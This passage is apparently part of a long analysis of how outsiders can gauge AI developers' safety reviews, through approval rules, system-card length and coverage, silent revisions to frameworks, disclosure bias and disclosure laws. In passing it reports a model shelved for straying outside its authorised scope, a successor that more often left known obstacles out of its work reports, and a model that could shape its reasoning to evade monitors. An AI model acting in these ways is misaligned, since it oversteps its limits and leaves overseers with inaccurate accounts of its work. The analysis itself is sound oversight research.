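The policy strictly limits who can do the review. The organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, the individual reviewers can't have close personal relationships with anyone there, and the Trust must approve the choice. But reviewers get the report within a week of its submission to the Board and the Trust, which normally happens after the two executives approve it. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days of that. Reviewers could embarrass the company or persuade it to change course, but the policy gives them no veto. Anthropic says it will try to have the outside review finished before the Board and the Trust review the report, and may require this later.

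OpenAI's newer arrangements also let outsiders see more of its decisions. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, an Italian news report from September 2026, describes plans to let private and nonprofit organisations assess safety cases for training, internal deployment and external deployment. Several assessments could run at the same time, for weeks or months. An assessor who found a serious flaw would have a strong argument for delay, but OpenAI would still decide.

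On 29 September, six companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI already had a board committee. The main question for judging sign-off is whether the committee and the auditor can delay a release or only examine the process afterwards.

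### Coding the rules

An outsider can compare approval rules by asking five questions about each tier:

1. How many people or bodies must consent?
2. Does any of them sit outside the management team responsible for products and revenue?
3. Can the safety reviewers block a release, or only advise?
4. What written evidence must the decision-makers receive?
5. Do the rules cover internal deployment?

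The table applies these questions to a lower and a higher tier at each company. For OpenAI, these are the High and Critical tiers in cybersecurity. For Anthropic, the lower tier is CB-1, the first of its two levels for chemical and biological weapons, and the higher tier is the automated-research threshold. The Anthropic columns describe approval of a Risk Report.

| | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical | Anthropic, lower | Anthropic, higher |
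|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required consents | 1 | 1 | 2, or 4 with a major marginal-risk argument | 2, or 4 with a major marginal-risk argument |
| Any outside management | No | No | Only when 4 must consent | Only when 4 must consent |
| Power of safety reviewers | Advisory group advises | Advisory group advises | Responsible Scaling Officer must approve | Responsible Scaling Officer must approve |
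| Written evidence | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | The same reports, with safeguards also covering development | Risk Report and internal feedback | The same, plus public outside review if heavily redacted |
| Internal deployment | Safeguards before large-scale use | Safeguards from development onwards | Covered if risks greatly exceed those already analysed | Always covered for large-scale, fully autonomous research |

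On paper, sign-off at both companies is more demanding at the higher-risk tier. The requirements for evidence and internal deployment get stricter, and no requirement gets looser. The number of approvals, their independence and the reviewers' power stay the same, so an outsider who only counted approvals would miss the difference.

The coding doesn't show which company is stricter. Anthropic requires two approvals and OpenAI requires one, but Anthropic's report can cover many models, while OpenAI's advisory group reviews each deployment under the framework. The Responsible Scaling Officer is an Anthropic employee, and the approval procedure doesn't cover what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. If one always deferred to the other, the second approval would add little.

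Under the April 2025 framework, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol would need the same listed safeguards, even though their tiers differ in Astra's High rating for AI self-improvement. That rating, the only difference between their tiers, requires security controls at the High standard, which both models already needed because of their cybersecurity and biology ratings. Any difference in treatment would therefore have to come from OpenAI's judgement or from newer rules. OpenAI did say it had tightened access to the more permissive versions of Astra, according to the system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes.

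### Approval in practice

Requiring an executive's approval doesn't ensure that the executive reads the evidence carefully. One executive might question the testers for a week and another might approve after a quick look at a summary, but both releases would have the same number of approvals. OpenAI documents the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and recommendation. The public gets OpenAI's own account of why it deployed the model.

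OpenAI's more recent description of the process is also less definite than its framework. Under the framework, the advisory group reviews the relevant reports for every covered deployment. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board committee. The new wording may simply cover many smaller decisions during training that never needed the group's attention, but it leaves unclear which decisions reach the group.

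An October 2024 account on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) describes several ways the company fell short of its own rules in the policy's first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests didn't use basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the testing interval from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. That reason is sensible, but the longer interval also made the deadline easier to meet, so better compliance afterwards wouldn't by itself show closer review.

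Developers sometimes do more than their rules require. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold at which its policy then required a written case about the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. But Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so it still published a sabotage report, which METR later reviewed. An outsider who coded only the policy would have missed this report.

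Two of Anthropic's current rules could help show whether people follow the process. Anthropic must share the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, who can report suspected breaches anonymously. Roughly once a year, it must also have an outside organisation check whether it followed its main procedures. That check could confirm that the right people approved a report, but it doesn't assess whether their judgement was sound, and the policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the result.

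### The model OpenAI held back

GPT-6.1 Astra is one of the few known cases in which a developer decided against a release because of testing. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), news emerged on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the plan because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI later cited the model as an example of holding back a release when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

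The public doesn't know who decided to hold the model back. Under the April 2025 framework, the chief executive could have followed the advisory group's recommendation against release or stopped the model without waiting for a recommendation, or the Board could have overruled a decision to release it. If the Board overruled the executives, that would be strong evidence that people outside management can stop a launch. If the chief executive made the decision alone, it would show that this chief executive was willing to stop one launch. In his November essay, Amodei asks whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back, and this case doesn't settle whether OpenAI was required to.

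A refusal to approve a release is more informative than a signature. Suppose a strict developer refuses one dangerous model in five and a lax developer refuses one in fifty. A refusal is then ten times as likely at the strict developer, but a signature doesn't distinguish the two because both collect one for every model they release. The absence of refusals is weaker evidence than a refusal. The strict developer would release five dangerous models in a row about 33% of the time and the lax one about 90% of the time, so five such releases without a refusal favour the developer being lax by less than three to one.

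The calculation assumes that both developers start with equally dangerous models. But a careless developer might refuse more releases because its training produces more dangerous models, while a careful one fixes the problems earlier and has no reason to refuse a release. A refusal also shows that the tests could affect the decision, but not how much work went into them.

Refusals are also hard to compare across levels of danger. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the released models on either side of GPT-6.1 Astra, were both Critical in cybersecurity. If OpenAI were quicker to stop models at that level, that would fit its claims. But to check this, an outsider would need to know how many lower-risk models it also dropped, and a company has little reason to announce that it abandoned a small model.

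What OpenAI did after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra would be more useful evidence. It released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after news of the shelving. According to the system card summary Mowshowitz quotes, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Published results for GPT-6.1 Astra on the same tests would help outsiders see whether OpenAI had fixed the problem that stopped its release. It would also help to know whether employees kept using GPT-6.1 Astra, because a company can refuse to release a model publicly and still use it internally.

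### Rules that change between releases

Approval rules can change within a few months, so an outsider has to check each model against the rules in force when it was released. The table uses the dates on Anthropic's policy page.

| Event in 2026 | Date | Policy version | Relevant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 released | 5 February | 2.2 | No Risk Reports under the policy yet |
| Claude Mythos Preview opened to employees | 24 February | 3.0, effective that day | Risk Reports introduced |
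| Claude Mythos Preview given to partners | 7 April | 3.1 | Automated-research threshold clarified five days earlier |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 released | 9 June | 3.3 | Novel-weapons threshold revised 14 days earlier |

On 29 April, version 3.2 of the policy gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. An outsider who applied the current policy to Mythos Preview's April release would wrongly assume the Trust had that power at the time. The employee release is even harder to classify, because Anthropic finished its 24-hour review and adopted the rewritten policy on the same day.

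The rewrite also changed what approval meant. Previously, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model that had crossed a threshold to go ahead once the company had put the required safeguards in place and done a follow-up assessment. The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Executives now sign off on whether the risk assessment is adequate, a broader judgement than whether particular safeguards are in place.

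The change in version 3.3 matters especially because Mythos 5 was not a clear-cut case under the revised threshold, CB-2. Anthropic said it revised the threshold to track the danger better, and the timing isn't evidence that it did so to get the model approved. Anthropic also published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, which outsiders can use to check whether Mythos 5 would have been classified differently under the old wording.

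OpenAI's rules were changing around the time of a major release too. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI released Astra 16 days later, on 3 September. In the April 2025 version of the framework, it had predicted another update before any of its models reached the Critical level. An outsider needs to establish which version applied on the release date before judging whether OpenAI followed its approval rules for Astra.

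Developers' summaries of their revisions often don't help enough. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks, except for three versions that could not be retrieved, along with each developer's explanation of its changes. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions and counted a change as material if it altered, for instance, who had to act, how binding the commitment was or what a test result would trigger. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the developer's explanation would learn about the change.

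For example, Zhu found 42 material changes between OpenAI's first framework and the April 2025 version. In its explanation, OpenAI identified 18 of them, referred vaguely to another 14 and left out 10. The share of silent changes is 57% if the vague cases count as silent (24 of 42) and 24% if they don't (10 of 42). OpenAI's list of updates didn't mention that the new version has only an optional clause on outside evaluation, whereas the first promised to keep enabling outside research and government access.

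Across the eight pairs for which the developer published an explanation, the explanations did not cover 64% of material changes on the strict count and 30% on the lenient one. On the strict count, they did not cover 71% of changes to commitments about governance, security and safeguards, compared with 61% of changes to commitments about testing. Approval rules belong to the governance group, so the commitments that matter most for sign-off are among those that explanations cover less well.

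Zhu classified 75% of changes to existing commitments as weakening, removing or moving them. Developers were silent about 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. The 75% excludes 173 new commitments. With those included, just under half of all material changes weakened, removed or moved a commitment. If rules loosen while models become more dangerous, a developer could follow its current rules fully and still require less for a dangerous model than it once required for a safer one.

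The study found large differences between developers. Google DeepMind's latest revision, version 3.1, strengthened ten commitments and weakened six. An earlier revision dropped the phrase "e.g. 2x" from a threshold for how much a model speeds up research, although the announcement described the thresholds as sharper. Meta's 2026 revision added 57 commitments, far more than it weakened. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions, and the one completed in June 2026 weakened 24 commitments and strengthened ten. An outsider classifying these companies' approval rules would therefore have to compare the full texts.

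Zhu's percentages are less certain than the finding that some changes went undisclosed. Claude models did much of the coding, including for Anthropic's own policy, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models often disagreed with Zhu about whether an explanation identified a change clearly or only vaguely. They agreed much more about whether it mentioned the change at all, so the lenient count is more reliable. Zhu's rules also counted a change as a weakening if it strengthened one part of a commitment and weakened another, but leaving out these mixed changes only lowers the 75% to 70%.

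Redlines show a reader every edit, which solves much of the problem. Anthropic has published them for five revisions, but not for the February 2026 rewrite, in which Zhu counted 86 material changes, 58 of them silent on the strict count. Version numbers aren't always reliable either, because Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file at the same address or under the same version label. Two of the replacements contained material changes. So an outsider who wants to know which approval rules applied to a release should save a copy of the framework on the release date.

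## How much a developer documents

The fourth public trace, the documentation a developer publishes, is the easiest to collect because anyone can count the pages of a system card on the day of release, while review dates and approvals often stay private. A developer that examines dangerous models more closely should have more to report about them. Its cards for those models should be longer, cover more risks, or explain each test in more depth, including the method, the number of cases, the score that would have caused concern and the uncertainty. Length is the simplest of these to measure, but it depends on many things besides the review.

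### Where the pages go

Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that presents developers' documents as trading cards, covers 28 models dated from April 2025 to September 2026. Nine are OpenAI's, seven are Anthropic's, and the other twelve come from seven developers. According to the site, GPT-6 Astra's card is about 28,000 words long. Astra was the first OpenAI model rated Critical, so its long card is consistent with documentation growing with danger, but one case can't establish a pattern.

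Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview has a reported length of 244 pages. The current version ends on page 245, probably because Anthropic added a page of corrections the day after publication. Its contents list shows how the pages divide:

| Part of the Claude Mythos Preview card | Pages |
|---|---|
| Title, corrections, abstract and contents | 9 |
| Introduction and release decision | 6 |
| Tests under the Responsible Scaling Policy | 31 |
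| Cybersecurity | 7 |
| Alignment | 91 |
| Model welfare | 39 |
| General capabilities | 15 |
| Staff impressions of the model | 20 |
| Appendix | 27 |

Anthropic withheld this model from the public largely because of its hacking abilities, yet cybersecurity takes up about 3% of the card, while staff impressions take up nearly three times as much. The short section isn't a sign of neglect, since Anthropic described the hacking tests further in a separate technical post, but a reader would be wrong to infer from page counts what had worried the company. The appendix includes tests of user wellbeing and political bias, which Anthropic considers less relevant for a model with so few users, and a list of web addresses Anthropic blocked during one benchmark.

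The passages about the review itself are short. The note on Anthropic's 24-hour review before internal use fills about two pages of the 245. OpenAI's section on the internal deployment of GPT-6 Astra is a little over 200 words long. OpenAI says the model had to pass alignment tests before internal use and that a period of restricted use preceded wider access, but it doesn't say how long that period lasted or what result would have stopped the model. Those two facts would be more useful to an outsider studying review intensity than several chapters of benchmark scores.

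By contrast, OpenAI devotes 28 pages of the same card to monitorability, which is how well people can detect bad behaviour by reading a model's reasoning. It found that Astra could control what appears in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. The length seems to reflect extra investigation prompted by a worrying trend. But a bad result also takes more explaining than a good one, so the same testing could have filled far fewer pages if Astra had done well.

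Companies also differ in how much they usually document. Mowshowitz called the GPT-5.6 card a light read by his standards and noted that OpenAI leaves out a lot that Anthropic includes. Comparing Mythos Preview's 245 pages with Astra's 28,000 words would mostly measure that difference, even after converting pages to words.

### Why a higher tier makes a longer card

The frameworks themselves make cards longer for more dangerous models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card has separate sections on tests for High biological capabilities, Critical biological capabilities, Critical cybersecurity capabilities and High self-improvement capabilities, along with additional assessments in each area. A model that comes nowhere near High doesn't need the Critical tests, and its developer has fewer safeguards to describe.

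Longer documentation for a riskier release reflects more review, because the developer ran more tests. But it would be just as long if the developer had hurried through every test. The extra length shows that the developer followed its framework's requirements for that risk tier, and an outsider could have predicted most of it from the framework.

Cards also gain sections over time, regardless of how dangerous the models are. Mythos Preview's was the first Anthropic card with a section of staff impressions. OpenAI's October cards include a mental-health benchmark that was not among the headings of Astra's card at launch. OpenAI also removes tests, including two older ones for prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material a model reads) that recent models had mastered. But a developer that adds more than it removes will publish longer cards each year.

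Suppose a developer releases four models in a year and their cards run to 60, 65, 70 and 75 pages, only because it adds five pages of new benchmarks each time. If the first two models are High and the last two are Critical, the average card is 62.5 pages for High and 72.5 for Critical, a difference due entirely to release order. Comparing models released together would avoid this problem, but developers often document them in one card.

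### One card for several models

The table shows where OpenAI documented eight of its releases in 2026. For updates and products built on an earlier model, it lists the tier OpenAI had given that model.

| Date | Release | Highest tier | Where OpenAI documented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, limited preview | High | One preview card for all three |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | High | One full card for all three |
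| August | Update to GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | High | Update card that relies on the earlier card for safeguards |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Its own card, about 28,000 words |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | High | Appendix to Astra's card |
| 29 September | dots | Critical | Appendix to Astra's card |
| 7 October | Update to GPT-6 Sol and Luna | High | Separate update card |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Critical | One card for both |

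OpenAI published two system cards for the same GPT-5.6 models. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) accompanied a launch limited to a small group of partners, which the company says it arranged at the US government's request. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed 13 days later. Adding their lengths would count much of the testing twice.

Dividing a joint card among its models is no easier. If a 90-page card covers three models, with 60 pages that apply to all of them and 10 on each, an outsider could credit each model with 90 pages, 30 pages, or the 70 that concern it. A competitor's 75-page card on a single model would look shorter by the first count, more than twice as long by the second, and slightly longer by the third. Treating a joint card as one observation is safest, though it leaves fewer cases to compare.

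The order of release also affects the length of a model's documentation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* explains that the company trained those two models with methods similar to Astra's, so it had less left to write about them. If Sol had come out first, it might have had the full card, with Astra in the appendix.

Appendices also lengthen the main document. After 29 September, Astra's card included material on Sol, Luna and dots, so a word count from October is higher than one from launch day even if OpenAI learned nothing more about Astra.

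### Which risks a card covers

Coverage is harder to inflate than length, because repeating a point doesn't cover a new risk. But it is hard to decide what counts as coverage. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, looked at 100 model cards on Hugging Face, the platform where developers share downloadable models, and at documents from five leading companies. They found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names, and even licence terms appeared under eight. A program that searched for one heading would miss cards that covered the same topic under another.

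Mamirov and colleagues coded eleven categories in the 100 cards as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards addressed architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% addressed safety evaluation, about 60% addressed bias and fairness, and only about 20% addressed interpretability. Mamirov and colleagues write that safety categories often fall below 50%, but among the figures they give, only interpretability does. The gap between technical and safety documentation is therefore narrower than they imply, except in level of detail, because the safety sections were often superficial.

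They then scored 50 models with an automated pipeline. For each topic, a search tool collects public documents, three language models label the coverage, and the majority decides. This cost less than $3 in total. Companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The worst gap was in testing for deception, where the 50 models lost 148 of a possible 200 points (4 per model), or 74%. The models lost 62% of the possible points for hallucinations and 58% for child safety.

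The weights suit a general transparency score better than a test of how closely developers review dangerous models. A card earns up to 13 points for describing the training data and how the developer processed it, but only 10 for covering cyber risk and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risk combined. Red-teaming results are worth 1 point, the same as energy use. The score also applies one checklist to every model, from a small image classifier to a model that can break into browsers. A developer could therefore score 80% on every release without the scores showing whether it examined the dangerous models more closely.

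An outsider could apply the Atlas's three labels to a different list of topics, based on what the developer's own framework requires at each tier. Without the labels, a one-line mention of sabotage testing and a 20-page account of it would both count equally as coverage.

### GPT-6 Astra beside two smaller releases

OpenAI's September and October documents use nearly the same headings in nearly the same order, so a reader can compare them section by section. The table compares Astra's card with the 7 October update card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and the 26 October addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra. It covers the headings from training data to the tests for whether a model deceives users.

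| Topic | GPT-6 Astra | Sol and Luna update | GPT-6.1 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internal deployment, before the safety tests | Yes | No | No |
| Difficult prompts, users under 18, images | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful requests that need the model to act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Jailbreaks | Fixed prompts and multi-turn attackers | Includes multi-turn attackers | One general heading |
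| Prompt injection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Health | Two tests | The same two and MentalHealthBench | The same two and MentalHealthBench |
| Hallucinations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How OpenAI trained the model's values | Yes | No | No |
| Obeying automatic review and warnings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Resisting a planted shortcut in hacking tasks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deceiving users | Coding deception, broken search tool | Blocker deception, broken search tool | Yes |

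OpenAI rated Astra the most dangerous of the three releases, and Astra's documentation covers the most topics, with sections on internal deployment and values training that the other two lack. This is consistent with OpenAI documenting riskier releases more fully, but Astra was also the first of its generation, and OpenAI had less reason to explain the shared training again a month later.

The missing hacking test is harder to explain by date. OpenAI left it out of the 7 October update but included it for Terra 19 days later, so the company had not retired it. The update covered models OpenAI had already documented in September, and it may have judged that their behaviour on this test was unlikely to have changed. That could be a sound reason for a narrower document if the aim is to assess added risk rather than absolute risk, but readers would need a brief explanation to know the omission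 was not an oversight.

Headings are also unreliable evidence of what a developer tested. If one report has a section called "coding deception" and the next has one called "blocker deception", these might be two versions of one test or two quite different tests. Someone tracking coverage by name would record one removal and one addition in either case.

### How much an entry lets a reader check

The entry on users under 18 in Astra's card is about 530 words long, but most of it describes OpenAI's principles, the protections it has built and its commitment to improving them. The test uses difficult examples drawn from real conversations, and Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories. The entry doesn't give the number of examples, a passing score or a margin of error. OpenAI also ran the test with its protections for young users in place, so a reader can't tell how much of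 the improvement came from the model and how much from the protections.

The entry on fixed jailbreak prompts is about 150 words long. OpenAI explains that attacking models wrote the prompts, that the score is the share of attacks the model refused, and that the brackets in the table are 95% confidence intervals. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. This detail matters most, because a model could otherwise score well by learning one attacker's style. The entry doesn't give a passing score either, but a reader can judge how far to trust the result.

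Outside testers can also reveal a lot in a short passage. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes, in about 90 words, a test called BioTIER that checks whether a model refuses dangerous biology questions and answers harmless ones. Sol correctly answered 99% of the safe prompts and refused 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%. The comparison shows a weakness in a model that its developer rated High in biology.

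| Entry | Approximate words | Method | Number of cases | Standard for comparison | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users under 18, Astra | 530 | Partly | No | Previous model | No |
| Fixed jailbreak prompts, Astra | 150 | Yes | No | Two previous models | 95% intervals |
| BioTIER, GPT-5.6 Sol | 90 | Partly | No | Best models' refusal rate | No |

None of the three entries gives the number of test cases in its text. If SecureBio used 50 high-risk prompts, Sol's true refusal rate could plausibly be from 52% to 78%. With 1,000 prompts, the range would be 63% to 69%. Both ranges are below 90%, so the missing number matters little here. It matters more when two scores are close. For requests about violent wrongdoing, OpenAI's August update gives a safety score of 0.967 for June's GPT-5.5 Instant and 0.959 for August's GPT-5.6 Sol. Chance alone could easily produce a gap that small with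 1,000 test conversations per model, but probably not with 10,000.

A clearly defined score can be more useful than extra pages. OpenAI reports that resistance to prompt injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, and specifies that this is an average per query, so a reader can estimate the effect of repeated attacks. If attempts were independent, a model at the old rate would withstand 100 in a row about 2% of the time, and a model at the new rate about 81% of the time. Readers could not have calculated this if OpenAI had reported only "a substantial improvement".

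Depth is the most useful of the three measures for judging a review, but it measures what the developer wrote, which can be a poor report of careful testing or a thorough account of a weak test. Coding depth also takes judgement, and the fairest comparison is between entries for the same test in two cards by the same developer. If the entry for the riskier model gives more cases, a clearer threshold and tighter intervals, the extra depth is unlikely to be padding.

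### Corrections after release

OpenAI changed Astra's card several times in its first month. On 9 September it clarified which alignment tests it had built after training, and added that finding no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It also removed a comparison chart it thought was confusing. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had misconfigured the original test.

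Anthropic corrected the Mythos Preview card within a day. It removed a quotation from Claude Opus 4.6 that it had wrongly attributed to Mythos Preview. It also revised its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group that assessed the model's welfare, to match the latest version of the group's report.

A company that never rechecks its results will publish no corrections, so corrections alone don't show that a review was careless. The HealthBench entry exists because someone found the mistake. Corrections to test results are more informative than corrections of typos, and those that change the conclusion about a dangerous capability would matter most. None of the changes described here moved a model to a different tier.

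Change logs also depend on the developer listing its changes. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each safety hazard an identifier, as security researchers do for software flaws, and recording fixes in the system card. An outsider could then see which problems testers had found in a dangerous model and whether a later version had fixed them. Counting hazards alone would still be misleading, since closer review would find more of them in an equally safe model.

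A model's test scores can change between cards even when no error has been corrected. OpenAI warns in its August update that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because its policies, graders and data change. A new card may also report scores for later versions of the older models. Readers comparing two models should use scores from a single card, and those comparing two reviews should save a dated copy of each card.

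### Releases without a card

Some releases have no card of their own. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but critics complained that it did not cover the Pro version. GPT-6 Sol and Luna are not among the 28 models in the Free Systems set, although OpenAI documented them in the appendix to Astra's card. Anyone relying only on the set might conclude that Sol and Luna had no safety documentation.

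Entering zero pages for every release without its own card would treat very different situations alike. A small update may need only a reference to an earlier card, while a new product with unfamiliar abilities needs its own tests. An outsider should record whether an earlier card covers the release, another model's card covers it, or no documentation can be found. Only the last is a gap in the public evidence, and even then the developer may have reviewed the model and published nothing.

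## How disclosure practices bias the comparison

Anyone can see when a release has no card, but an undisclosed review is harder to notice. Disclosure bias arises when the published reviews differ systematically from the unpublished ones. If a developer chose at random which reviews to describe publicly, the average of the published ones would be noisier but not biased. A large disclosure bias would undermine the outsider's argument, which assumes that the published cases represent all cases.

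### Six filters between a review and the public

Information about a review can disappear, or come out unexpectedly, at several points.

| Filter | Effect on the public record | Releases it affects most |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's choice | Leaves out dates, test counts or results that nobody requires | Depends on what the developer wants to show |
| Law | Adds documents the developer might have kept private | Large models from large companies |
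| Evaluators' contracts | Leave out outside testers' dates and findings | Models that outsiders tested before release |
| Redaction | Removes passages from published documents | Models with dangerous knowledge or valuable training methods |
| Leaks and tips | Add facts the developer did not plan to publish | Models that attract attention |
| No release | Usually removes the whole system card | Models that alarmed reviewers, and models for internal use |

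A developer also can't publish what it hasn't noticed. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the February assessment had left out the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback on its models. For six months, outsiders had a rating based on an incomplete review. Anthropic apparently didn't know about the omission either, so better disclosure rules would not have helped.

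### What missing reviews do to an average

Suppose a developer has made ten releases in a high-risk tier and ten in a low-risk tier. In each tier it reviewed five models for 5 days and five for 15 days, so both tiers average 10 days and riskier releases don't get longer reviews. The table shows what an outsider would calculate under different disclosure practices.

| Reviews the developer publishes | High tier, average days | Low tier, average days | Apparent extra scrutiny for the high tier |
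|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| High: long ones only. Low: all | 15 | 10 | +5 |
| High: all. Low: long ones only | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| High: short ones only. Low: all | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| Long ones only, in both tiers | 15 | 15 | 0 |

Every figure the developer publishes is true. In the second row, the developer might want to reassure people about its dangerous models and see no need to for the others. The third row could result from a law that covers only dangerous models. The fourth could happen if the dangerous models that took longest to review were never released. In the last row, the outsider gets the right difference by luck, though both averages are too high.

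An outsider who knows that five high-tier reviews are missing can calculate how far off the average might be. In the second row, the five published reviews total 75 days. If each missing review lasted between 0 and 30 days, all ten total between 75 and 225 days, and the true average is between 7.5 and 22.5 days. The low tier averages 10 days. The high tier's average could therefore be anywhere from 2.5 days shorter to 12.5 days longer, so the outsider can't tell which tier got more review.

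The 30-day ceiling is a guess, but it affects only the upper end of the range. To conclude that the high tier got more review, the outsider must know that the five missing reviews averaged more than 5 days. In this example they average exactly 5. A legal minimum of 6 days for dangerous models would settle the question, because the high tier would then average at least 10.5 days.

Fewer missing reviews would also settle the comparison. With three high-tier reviews missing and seven published ones of 15 days each, the high-tier average is at least 10.5 days, even if the missing reviews took no time. With four missing and six published, it could be as low as 9 days. If five reviews were missing from each tier and the published ones all lasted 15 days, the difference between the tiers' averages could be anywhere from −15 to +15 days.

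This calculation requires the number of missing reviews. An outsider who doesn't know whether the developer reviewed ten dangerous models or forty can't set any useful limit on the average. A developer could help a great deal by publishing each year how many models it reviewed in each tier, which would reveal almost nothing about any particular model.

Recent models cause a separate problem, because longer reviews enter the record later. Suppose a developer starts reviewing two models on 1 September, a harmless one for 20 days and a dangerous one for 90, and releases each when its review ends. An outsider who collects data on 1 November will find only the harmless one. The dangerous models with the shortest reviews will be the first to appear among those that began review in the autumn, so a developer that had just started reviewing dangerous models for longer would look careless for a few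 months.

### Models that stay inside the company

In August 2026, Anthropic had no plans to sell its most capable known model. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company disclosed the model in its latest risk report, where it also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low.

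Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, it was only 1.5 points ahead. A second internal model, Model 1, is broadly similar to the Mythos models, and Anthropic doesn't expect to deploy it widely.

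A list of Anthropic's releases would leave out both models. How this affects the comparison depends on why a developer keeps a model internal. Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2 may be specialised for internal work, or that Anthropic may consider it too capable or dangerous to release. If companies mostly hold back models that worried their reviewers, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, the missing reviews are probably long ones and the public record understates scrutiny of dangerous models. If they mostly hold back tools that they checked quickly and then used internally, the record overstates that scrutiny.

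Periodic risk reports partly fill this gap, because they can include models with no release date. But they come out months apart, and each covers events only up to a cutoff date. Mowshowitz notes that the cutoff for the August report was 15 July. A model that employees started using on 16 July could stay out of Anthropic's regular reports until the following winter, though the company's policy requires an earlier update for some internal models.

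### What the law makes public

Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explain that the idea behind California's SB 53 is to trust AI companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and to give government bodies the power to check it. They write that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York, whose RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and in Illinois, with SB 315. The EU uses a voluntary code that helps companies show that they comply with its AI Act.

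The table leaves out Illinois and simplifies the other three.

| Rules | Models covered | What the public gets | What authorities get |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with most duties limited to companies earning over $500 million a year | The company's safety framework, and a report with each new or substantially modified model | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, and serious incidents, normally within 15 days |
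| New York, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | Serious incidents within 72 hours |
| EU code, published in 2025 | General-purpose models with systemic risk, which the EU presumes above 10²⁵ operations, from companies that sign | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where these help to assess or reduce the risk | The full framework and model reports, and serious incidents |

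California law requires a company's public report on each model to summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which it used outside evaluators. That makes it harder to release a dangerous model with no safety documentation. But the law doesn't require the company to state how long the review took or how much time the evaluators had, so outsiders get a more complete set of documents but not necessarily more complete data on review time.

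Internal models are mostly out of public view. Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it gives third parties access for purposes other than developing or evaluating it, so employees can use a model without triggering a public report. The largest companies must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they propose. The public can't get these summaries through California's public records law. If a company used a model like Model 2 internally for a year, outsiders might know nothing about the review, even if the state knew a good deal.

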